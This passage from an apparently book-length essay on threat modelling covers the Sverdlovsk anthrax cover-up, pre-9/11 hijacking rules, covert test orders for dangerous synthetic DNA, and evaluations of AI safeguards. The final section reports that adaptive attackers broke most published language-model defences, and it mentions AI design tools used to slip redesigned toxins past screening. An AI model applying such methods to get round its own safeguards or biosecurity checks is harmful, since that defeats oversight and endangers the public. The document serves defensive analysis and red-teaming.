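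Better evidence appeared after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two Russian pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, although the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Their findings appeared in an American journal in March 1993. Meselson (1993) explained in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the victims had inhaled the spores, which is hard to reconcile with infection from bad meat.

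Meselson had meanwhile taken a team to the city, where they interviewed physicians and victims' families and copied dates from gravestones. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the team identified 77 people who had fallen ill, of whom 66 had died. They mapped where the patients had lived and worked, and most of these places fell inside a narrow strip that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. Weather records showed that a northerly wind had blown along that line shortly before people fell ill. Contaminated meat would not explain this pattern, because there is no reason why the places where people bought or ate it should lie downwind of the facility.

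The map located the source but could not by itself prove a breach of the convention, which allows defensive research on dangerous agents. Evidence of the work's purpose came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an offensive programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. Defectors have reasons to exaggerate the importance of what they know, and outsiders could not check all of Alibek's claims. But his central claim, that the programme continued in breach of the treaty, no longer depends on his word, because President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Yeltsin also told a newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Even so, many in Russia still treat the cause as an open question, according to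 The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*.

An accident, the defectors and a change of government exposed the programme, and the treaty's complaint procedure played no part. Thirteen years passed between the outbreak and Yeltsin's admission.

### Why Soviet officials suspected the United States

Soviet officials had reasons to think the United States was cheating. Nixon's order allowed research on offensive uses where it was necessary for defence, and much of that research remained secret. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins despite the order to destroy them. Wampler writes that the stock could have sickened or killed millions of people. In 1964 a retired general who had run the American programme had claimed that biological weapons could stop a Soviet attack on Western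 Europe. Wampler concludes that this evidence made the Soviets suspect that the United States had never given up its weapons, and that the revelations probably helped motivate their own programme.

The Senate committee exposed the CIA's stock in 1975, two years after the Soviet leadership had ordered the Soviet programme's expansion. The discovery may have strengthened Soviet suspicion of American cheating, but it cannot have started the programme. Officials who were breaking the treaty also had a motive to believe that everyone else was, and an allegation of American cheating would have been useful to them whether or not they believed it.

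Alibek's account is some evidence that the belief was sincere. He said he worked for years believing that the Americans had a secret programme like his. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former weapons sites in the United States, and what he saw persuaded him that the American programme had ended. He said the delegation was nevertheless expected to report that it was still running.

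Without inspections, a state that obeys the ban also has no good way to prove it. After 1969 the United States had ended its offensive programme, apart from what the CIA kept back, but it could offer Moscow little more than its word. The 1988 report that contained Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* urged both countries to open their declared defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

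### What the ban achieved without inspectors

Other countries also broke their word. South Africa had ratified the convention by the time it began a covert programme in the 1980s, and Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, built weapons in the same decade. These countries were few compared with the number that had the laboratories to do the same. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, centres his defence of the convention on this point. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and that the convention played a major part in limiting their spread.

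It is difficult to say how large that part was. If the weapons were as unattractive to most armed forces as the American reviewers thought in 1969, many states would have stayed away from them without a treaty. The ban probably had the most effect in countries where opinion was divided, because it gave officials who opposed a programme a legal argument and made it harder for a government to defend one in public. Even the Soviet leadership felt it had to hide its programme behind a civilian organisation and invent an explanation for the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Stigma made cheating harder, but evidently not hard enough to stop a government that had already decided to cheat.

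In a threat model, the convention can reasonably lower the estimate of how many states will try to build biological weapons. It should not lower the estimate of what a state can do once it has decided to try, because the state still has its laboratories and scientists after signing. American planners kept the two questions partly separate by continuing defensive research and intelligence work, but they wrongly treated the risk from a state that did try as small because they themselves had found little use for the weapons.

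Inspections would have changed some of this. Opponents argue that a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, so a clean report might create false confidence while inspectors expose commercial and defence secrets. The George W. Bush administration gave similar reasons in July 2001 when it rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the convention, ending negotiations that had begun in the 1990s. The objection is weaker for a programme as large as Biopreparat than for a small, well-disguised one. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts restricted what they could see, but they still left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. Even inspectors who miss some things may force a cheating state to work on a smaller scale.

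Access is also difficult to maintain. In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities. The visits broke down within a few years, largely over access to Russian military laboratories, which some Western officials still suspected. If a government can keep inspectors out of the most suspicious buildings, inspection still depends on its consent.

### Verification talks in 2026

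Members of the convention returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty in seven areas, including compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Guthrie (2025) reported that the group did not adopt a final report at its December 2025 session. It met again in February and August 2026.

By the end of the August session, the treaty's secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or in informal talks. The figure overstates how close they are to inspections. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional until they accept the whole text, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures. Much of the argument over verification concerns what a proposed working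 group would be allowed to discuss and whether any arrangements it devised could be binding, so full agreement on the report would start another round of talks.

Members disagree about what kind of system the drafting should produce. Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the choice as one between a binding treaty with mandatory inspections and a flexible approach in which states opt in to individual measures. The flexible approach is easier to negotiate and would let willing states reassure one another, but a state with something to hide could stay out. Dando and Whitby (2025) think an effective convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those that already apply to chemical weapons, and they see little prospect of rapid progress.

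The working group's last session is due in Geneva on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Its report then goes to a review conference in 2027, and the one after that is due in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic, but that without an agreement the process risked "imploding". Guthrie heard some delegates wonder privately whether to move the effort to another forum. He thinks the obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

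## Airline hijacking rules before 11 September 2001

American aviation officials also misjudged what an enemy wanted, though they had better evidence for their view than the people who had assessed the Soviet Union. For decades most hijackers had wanted something a government could give them, such as asylum or the release of prisoners, and officials wrote the rules for airports and crews with them in mind. On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners to use as missiles. Two hit the World Trade Center in New York, one hit the Pentagon and one crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

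The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report examined each layer of aviation security in place on the morning of the attacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the rules, and the airlines and airports had to carry them out. The FAA relied on defence in depth, but most of its layers were weak against a hijacker who was willing to die.

The FAA worried more about bombs than about hijackers. Nobody had hijacked an airliner inside the United States for ten years, and officials thought explosives were deadlier than guns and harder to keep off a plane.

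### Prescreening and checkpoints

The FAA's no-fly list contained 12 names. A State Department list of known and suspected terrorists contained about 60,000, including two of the hijackers, but the FAA had not received their names. This failure had more to do with agencies not sharing information than with any theory about attackers.

Airlines also ran a computer program called CAPPS, which compared passengers with a profile and selected some for extra attention. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* records that either the program or a check-in agent selected ten of the 19 hijackers, including Mohamed Atta, who flew the first plane into the World Trade Center. But selection affected only checked baggage, and four of the ten had not checked any. Airline staff tested a selected passenger's suitcases for explosives or kept them off the plane until the passenger had boarded. Holding back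 a suitcase stops a bomber who plans to send his bag on the flight and stay behind, but not a bomber who is willing to die or a hijacker with a knife in his pocket.

Until 1997, screeners also searched selected passengers' carry-on bags more thoroughly. The FAA dropped that requirement mainly because it feared the searches could be discriminatory and cause delays, but the 9/11 Commission thought the change also reflected the belief that the main threat was a bomber who wanted to live.

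Checkpoint metal detectors reacted to anything with at least as much metal as a small handgun. The airlines' FAA-approved screening guide allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches. FAA officials did not consider such knives menacing, most local laws allowed people to carry them, and finding them would have required much more sensitive detectors. In 1993 officials rejected a ban on all knives because false alarms would have lengthened the queues. These reasons were sensible if a hijacker needed a weapon that could hold off the authorities for hours on a runway, but men who planned to seize the controls within minutes and never land could use much less powerful weapons.

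The hijackers bought small knives and took test flights. The 9/11 Commission's preliminary statement, *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, concluded that they had made a plan they expected to work at any checkpoint, without relying on a sloppy screener. The Los Angeles Times' *How Did Hijackers Get Past Airport Security?*, published the same month as the attacks, similarly concluded that they had not breached the system but had "slipped through its loopholes".

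There were two exceptions. At Dulles airport, near Washington, two hijackers set off both metal detectors, and a screener with a hand-held wand let them through without finding out what had triggered the alarms. Callers on two of the flights also reported Mace or pepper spray, which the rules prohibited, and the 9/11 Commission's *The Four Flights* does not establish how the hijackers got it on board. Better screening might have caught the spray, but the hijackers would probably have kept their knives, because screeners who found a small knife usually gave it back.

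### The Common Strategy and the cockpit door

The crews on the hijacked planes had been trained in the Common Strategy, a procedure the FAA had developed with the airlines and the FBI based on scores of past hijackings. Crews learned to accommodate hijackers rather than overpower them, to talk passengers out of heroic action, and to play for time and land as soon as possible so that the police or the military could take over. The FAA's records showed that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully, and one official told the Commission that "suicide wasn't in the game plan" of hijackers.

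This procedure weakened the cockpit door as well. Crews were supposed to keep the door locked in flight, but it was not hardened, and regulations required that people be able to get through it quickly in an emergency. When someone proposed reinforced doors in early 2001, the chairman of the pilots' union's security committee said he would open even a vault door if a hijacker had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. This followed from his training, since a pilot who believes that giving in will save lives has good reason to open the door. In an attack tree, threatening the crew would have been an easy branch that bypassed any lock.

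The hijackers took advantage of the Common Strategy. They claimed to have bombs, which were probably fake. On the first plane, one of them tried to tell the passengers to stay quiet because they were returning to the airport, but he broadcast the message to air traffic control by mistake. The hijackings looked to the crews like the kind they had trained for, and investigators found that the crews had no reason to depart from their training. No air marshals were on the planes, because the FAA thought domestic hijacking was under control and assigned none of the country's 33 marshals to domestic flights.

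The plan for military help had the same fault. It assumed that a hijacked plane would be easy to identify, that officials would have time to pass a request up to the Pentagon, and that the hijackers would want to land. Fighters were to follow five miles behind the plane and observe it. On three of the four planes the hijackers turned off the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers. Controllers in Boston bypassed the official channels and telephoned the military directly, which gave it nine minutes' notice of the first crash. The military had less notice of each of the other three.

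### Why the warnings did not change the model

Evidence that some hijackers were willing to die had been accumulating for years. In December 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an Air France airliner. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) judges that the group most likely meant to blow it up over Paris, but may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. French commandos stormed the plane in Marseille before the hijackers could do either. Either plan would have killed the hijackers too, so the case already contradicted the assumption behind the Common Strategy.

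In 1995 a man who had helped plan the bombing of several airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In 1998 intelligence agencies heard of a plan to crash a plane into the World Trade Center and of another to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city, but they could not confirm either.

In August 1999, FAA analysts listed a suicide hijacking among the main ways al-Qaeda might seize an aircraft, but called it "an option of last resort" because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a jailed cleric, and other prisoners. The analysts had some reason to expect bargaining, since President Clinton had received a report in December 1998 of a plot to hijack a plane and free Rahman. But they assumed that any al-Qaeda hijacking would have the same aim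 as that plot.

In 2000 and early 2001 the FAA gave airlines and airports a presentation that raised the possibility of suicide hijackings and then dismissed it: "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". In briefings that spring, the FAA told airports that a hijacker who wanted a spectacular suicide would probably prefer a domestic flight, but the rules for domestic flights did not change.

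One reason was how much evidence the FAA required before acting. The Commission found that the FAA historically took decisive action only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot. A group that keeps its plans secret rarely provides such evidence before it attacks, so the FAA was almost certain to learn about a new kind of hijacker only after a first successful attack.

Many officials also took ten years without a domestic hijacking as proof that the checkpoints worked. Yet government inspectors had reported for about twenty years that screeners often missed even obvious test items. More likely, few people had tried. Stricter rules would also have cost the airlines money and delayed their passengers, and one longtime FAA official described the airlines' approach to security regulation as "decry, deny and delay".

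### The objection from hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was easier to predict than it was, once we know how it turned out. The Commission began its analysis with a remark by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports. A leading expert on suicide terrorism had told an aviation security conference in 1997 that he didn't expect the tactic to be used against aircraft. According to AVweb's *FAA Critiqued In 9/11 Report*, an FAA spokeswoman responded to a more detailed staff report in 2005 by saying the agency had lacked "specific information about means or methods".

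The old model had also served passengers well. A crew that fought every hijacker who wanted asylum would have got people killed needlessly. As far as the Commission's investigators knew, no terrorist had piloted an airliner in an attack before 2001. An official who proposed abandoning the Common Strategy in 1999 would have had to argue that a rare and unproven danger outweighed a common one.

The Commission replied that nobody had needed a flash of genius. Terrorists had already used truck bombs driven by men who expected to die, and in October 2000 al-Qaeda used a boat in the same way against an American warship, the USS *Cole*. It was not a great leap from there to aircraft. What the government lacked, the Commission argued, was a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods for anticipating surprise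 attacks, chiefly by the Soviet Union. The Commission reduced them to four steps:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify signs that would point to the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least ones that give earlier warning.

The Commission found no evidence that anyone had regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda, except to its work on weapons of mass destruction. Analysts who had applied them to attacks using aircraft would have put themselves in the attackers' place, much as Heuer recommends, and would soon have seen that the hard part was finding someone able to fly a large jet and willing to die. They would then have known to watch for flight training. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona reported his suspicions about men attending flight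 schools there. In August officials arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and the CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". These reports did not prompt a warning because nobody was watching for flight training as a sign of an attack.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because the Commission knew which scenario to run through its four steps. Analysts in 1999 would have produced dozens of scenarios, each with its own warning signs, and might have ranked this one low, as the FAA did. The fourth step is easier to defend because it depends less on a correct prediction. Officials only had to ask what would happen at each layer of security if the hijacker did not want to negotiate. The Commission thought such a review could have led officials to search the passengers whom CAPPS selected, put air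 marshals on domestic flights, harden cockpit doors and warn crews about a different kind of hijacking.

Some of these measures were cheap, and searching selected passengers would have helped against ordinary hijackers too. The FAA could also have kept the Common Strategy for hijackers who made demands, and told crews how to recognise those who did not by signs such as attacking the pilots and taking the controls. Its training material gave crews no guidance on what to do if violence broke out.

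### The passengers of United 93

The fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93, left Newark more than 25 minutes late, so its hijackers entered the cockpit at 9:28, after other planes had hit both towers of the World Trade Center. At 9:24, a United dispatcher had warned the pilots to beware of intruders in the cockpit because two aircraft had struck the towers. At 9:26, the captain asked him to confirm the message.

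The hijackers of United Flight 93 told the passengers that they had a bomb and ordered them to sit. But at least ten passengers and two crew members reached people on the ground by telephone, and at least five of the calls included discussion of the attacks in New York. One caller said that the passengers had voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The passengers began their assault at 9:57. The hijacker at the controls rolled the plane from side to side and pitched it up and down to throw them off balance, then crashed it when they seemed to be seconds from breaking into the cockpit. All 33 passengers and seven crew members died. The plane was about 20 minutes from Washington by air, where the hijacker had meant to hit the Capitol or the White House.

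The passengers on United 93 had no better weapons or training than those on the other planes, but they knew what the hijackers intended. That knowledge was not enough by itself. A passenger on the second plane told his mother by telephone that people were thinking of storming the cockpit, but the plane hit the tower four minutes later. On the third plane, at least one passenger learned of the crashes in New York, and there is no record of an attempt to retake the plane. The passengers on United 93 also had nearly half an hour between the hijacking and their assault, and they faced four hijackers instead of five. Still, they probably would not have taken the risk if they had expected to land.

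### What changed afterwards

In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, which took over screening from the airlines' contractors. The government put many more marshals on domestic flights, and by 2003 American airliners had reinforced cockpit doors. Strong doors are now worth having because crews learn to keep them shut and defend the cockpit, even when a hijacker threatens people in the cabin. In early 2001 the union official expected to do the opposite.

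The new reinforced cockpit door protects against an attacker in the cabin, but not against one of the pilots. In 1999, two years before the attacks, an EgyptAir jet crashed off Massachusetts, and the most plausible explanation was that one of its pilots had flown it into the sea. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door. The captain tried to break it down, but the co-pilot flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

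## Screening of synthetic DNA orders, tested by covert purchases

Outsiders have tested the companies that make DNA to order by placing orders that a careful company ought to question. Biologists buy such DNA every day. They send a sequence, the string of letters that describes a piece of DNA, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. A few sequences belong to dangerous viruses or carry the instructions for making a toxin. An attacker who has learned from a book or a chatbot what he needs must still obtain the material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that this makes the companies one of the few chokepoints between knowledge and a weapon.

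### How a company checks an order

Companies that screen orders use software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether anything about the request seems suspicious, then fill, delay or refuse the order. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the first to look for dangerous sequences. After the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, the company agreed to try a program that compared orders with the government's list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that nobody may possess without official authorisation.

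Blue Heron screened its orders voluntarily, and so did the companies that followed it. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol and handle an estimated 80 per cent of the world's orders. The American government published guidance in 2010, but it was not binding and the industry continued to govern itself, according to *Screening State of Play*. In June 2026 most screening was still voluntary and unevenly applied, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026).

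Screening depends on the seller agreeing to do it. Companies that screen have to pay for it, and some of their competitors don't. The suppliers form an OR node in an attack tree, because an attacker needs only one of them to fill his order. The strictest company's screening therefore doesn't make the attack any harder if he can buy the same DNA from the laxest.

### The Guardian's purchase in 2006

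In November 2005 New Scientist magazine questioned 16 firms and found that some made next to no checks on the order or the customer (*Your bioweapon is in the mail*, 2005). James Randerson, a science correspondent at the Guardian, decided to buy some DNA instead. In May 2006 he emailed the biological engineer Drew Endy for advice on investigating how easily someone could order the DNA of human pathogens (Randerson and Endy, 2006). In June he reported that a British company had sent a short piece of smallpox DNA to his home address.

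Morton's *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (2006) found that the company had not run the sequence through screening software. Randerson had ordered a version with three small changes meant to make it harmless, according to an agency report in Trend's *Deadly viruses can be assembled with purchases over the Internet* (2006).

The piece Randerson bought was also tiny, at 78 letters compared with about 185,000 in the smallpox genome, or roughly one part in 2,400. The Guardian conceded that building the virus was beyond a "kitchen chemist" and would take money, a basic laboratory and people with PhD-level training. The Register's *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006) repeated this with some amusement. In *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes*, the biotechnologist Carlson (2006) called the article neither well reported nor particularly useful. Morton thought it showed a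 gulf between what biologists consider routine and what shocks everyone else.

These are good objections to the headline about assembling a deadly virus. They matter less to the narrower finding that a company had sent part of a notorious pathogen to a private house without checking what it was. The company had assumed that anyone who ordered DNA had an ordinary reason to. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* treats the purchase as the moment the risks of an unregulated industry became evident.

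### Orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus

In October 2023, more than a decade after the industry adopted a common protocol, researchers at MIT ordered DNA fragments from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. The FBI had approved the test. Esvelt (2024), the biologist who led the team, told a Senate committee that the buyer had used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and had claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. The delivery address also had no laboratory, according to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026).

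Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped DNA. Esvelt testified that together they had supplied enough to make the infectious virus three times. Quillette reports that only one company noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety arrangements. The researchers also obtained the genetic material for ricin, a plant toxin. They had lightly disguised the orders and concluded that nearly all screening practices in October 2023 had failed to reject them, according to a passage quoted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

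The companies had assumed that the buyer was who he claimed to be, although his own account of himself should have raised questions. They had also assumed that he was dealing with only one company. Each supplier saw only its own part of the purchase and could not know what the others were sending. The dismissed technician in the waterworks example exploited the same limitation when he divided his questions among several AI providers.

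American law had the same gap. The rules on select agents cover complete sequences that can generate a dangerous virus but not fragments of them, so the companies had no legal duty to monitor or restrict what they sold. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) therefore argue in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that screening will remain ineffective, however accurate it becomes, unless the government regulates the fragments as select agents too. That would impose a legal duty where screening is now voluntary. It would also burden laboratories that use harmless pieces of influenza virus for vaccines and diagnostic tests, and the size of that burden would depend on which fragments the government chose to cover.

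The companies can fairly reply that they broke no law, as Esvelt told the senators, and that no supplier could have seen the whole picture alone. Major American suppliers have since endorsed legislation that would cover the entire American market, including competitors that skip the checks.

How close the purchase came to a weapon is less clear. Esvelt acknowledged that the 1918 virus may not be able to cause a pandemic today. The abstract of his team's paper says that a "skilled individual" could generate the virus from the fragments, but the main text refers to "modest laboratory skills", which many more people have. Scientists had already disagreed about how much skill such work requires when the Canadian virologist David Evans made a close relative of smallpox from mail-order DNA. The World Health Organization wrote that his method had not required exceptional knowledge or skill, but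 Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* quotes Evans as saying that it takes "a tremendous amount of technical skill". The MIT test measured only one of the steps that an attacker would have to complete, and its result does not show how many people could complete the others.

### Designs that the software did not recognise

Screening software can catch a dangerous order only if it resembles something already on a list. The American list of select agents has 63 entries, and items under export control bring the total to about 150, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. AI tools for designing proteins weaken this method because they can propose a version of a protein that has a different sequence but is meant to do the same job.

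In October 2023, the same month as the MIT orders, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began testing whether screening software would catch redesigned toxins. They used freely available design tools to rework ricin and then a wider set of 72 legally controlled proteins, and sent the designs to companies whose software screens DNA orders. Accounts differ on whether two or four companies received the first ricin designs, but all report that almost none of the designs raised an alarm. At worst, all of them passed, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

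The software makers then updated their databases and adjusted their programs. In a second trial, the tools caught 97 per cent of the sequences rated most dangerous, GlobalSpec reports. The work was published in Science as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

It is hard to estimate the real danger from either figure, because the study took place entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so some of the designs that escaped detection might not have worked, and the rating of which were most dangerous was itself a prediction. The 97 per cent figure also reflects the design tools of the time. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that predicting proteins of concern that nobody has created yet would be a significant future challenge.

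The researchers told the people who could fix the flaw before telling the public, much as computer security teams do with a software vulnerability. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, received an early draft and advised them against distributing it. Screening companies shipped their fixes before the paper appeared, and the journal modified its peer review. The team placed the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation that decides who may see them. By Kerckhoffs's principle, this secrecy can only delay attackers, since they can download design tools as easily as Microsoft did. Lasting protection has to come from updates to the screening, and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points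 out that someone must keep paying for them.

### Why a purchase tells more than a questionnaire

If a regulator had asked the same 38 companies in 2023 whether they screened their orders, many could truthfully have said yes. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt stresses that his team got its material easily even from companies that check for hazardous sequences. A questionnaire shows which procedures exist, while a covert order also shows whether staff act on a warning and what happens when the customer lies. Covert orders can also expose failures that no single company is responsible for. The 36 that supplied the team might each have described their own checks accurately without the regulator learning that together they had provided the genetic material for a virus.

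The Microsoft study falls between the two methods. It tested real software on difficult designs, as red teams do with AI models, but the companies knew about the test and there was no customer for them to check.

A covert test has to include some of the conduct that screening is meant to catch. The MIT buyer gave a false name and a false employer, and without the FBI's approval the police would have had trouble telling him from a real plotter. The tester also ends up holding real material, which is one reason to alter it in advance, as Randerson did, or to run the test entirely on a computer, as Microsoft did. The count of 36 out of 38 describes the industry in October 2023 and does not show how likely a real attacker would be to succeed today.

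Publishing the results could also help attackers, because a list of the companies that failed would show them where to order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily identify a lax supplier. But customers can't avoid a company they don't know has failed, so the pressure to improve has to come from a regulator who sees the full results.

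Monrad and colleagues also propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests. That would be a great improvement on October 2023, but some suppliers would still fail. Much of the protection would then come from attackers not knowing which suppliers those are, and this would be less effective against someone patient enough to try several.

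### The rules in late 2026

The US government revised its voluntary screening guidance in 2023, and an order by President Biden made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump's order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left suppliers unsure what would follow. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained that October that companies would soon have to catch sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble, but the promised guidance had not appeared.

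The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their federal funding and remain ineligible for it for up to five years.

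Under the policy, NIST will also red-team the suppliers and their software to test whether screening works, whereas earlier rules relied on companies to vouch for themselves. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which will make it possible for the first time to compare suspicious orders from different companies. Endy, now at Stanford, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science.

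But the penalties reach only people who take federal money. Privately funded laboratories and people spending their own savings have not agreed to the policy's terms, so the government cannot punish them for ignoring those terms. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but nothing requires them to. The policy is also an executive one, so a later administration can revise it.

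Only Congress can close that gap. In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers. The House bill, introduced on 31 August, was still in committee according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Policy Lenses* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already aiming for a combined version early in the next Congress. California has been considering its own law, though The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state rules.

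Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to a January 2026 briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. Suppliers with enough business elsewhere would not have that incentive. China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count, and the newsletter calls for Washington and Beijing to put screening on the agenda of their AI talks.

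## Testing AI safeguards with fixed attacks and with attackers who adapt

Software that compares DNA orders with a list can miss a dangerous protein that somebody has redesigned. AI developers risk a similar mistake when they test a safeguard against a static list of known attacks, because an adaptive attacker's method probably won't be on it. Researchers have known for years that static and adaptive tests give very different results. In the summer of 2026, two teams tested the same OpenAI model within weeks of each other. One found no way through its safeguards, and the other found one in every round.

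### Defences for image classifiers

The evidence begins with image-recognition programs. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program mislabels it. Attackers usually find the alteration by calculating the gradient, which identifies the small changes to the image that would increase the program's error most.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors claimed that their defences worked even against an attacker who could inspect the whole program. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which are useless as a guide for an attack. An attack program that follows such a gradient fails to find images that fool the classifier, so the defence looks strong even though those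 images exist. Athalye and colleagues identified three types of obfuscated gradient and developed a way round each.

Researchers decided that they should attack their own defences adaptively before publishing. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be tailored to the defence.

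People who invent a defence have blind spots about it. They also have an incentive not to break it, because a successful attack would undermine the paper they want to publish. Both are reasons to use the separate red teams that Google DeepMind's researchers recommend.

### Twelve defences for language models

Many developers of defences for language models went back to testing them against fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Most developers reused old attack prompts, and others ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tried to break 12 published defences.

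There were four kinds of defence. Some add instructions to the prompt that tell the model what to trust, and others train the model on examples of attacks. Others use filters, which are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs. The rest depend on a secret, such as a hidden test phrase, that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

Nasr and colleagues also used four kinds of attacker. One program worked from gradients, another used reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), a third used a language model to revise its most promising attempts repeatedly, and the fourth kind was human. For each defence, they chose the attacker they thought most likely to succeed. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, not how much computation it would take to break.

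The inventors of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. For example, a training method called MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent of attacks in a fixed test and 96 per cent when the attacker adapted. Another training method, Circuit Breakers, failed every time against adaptive attackers.

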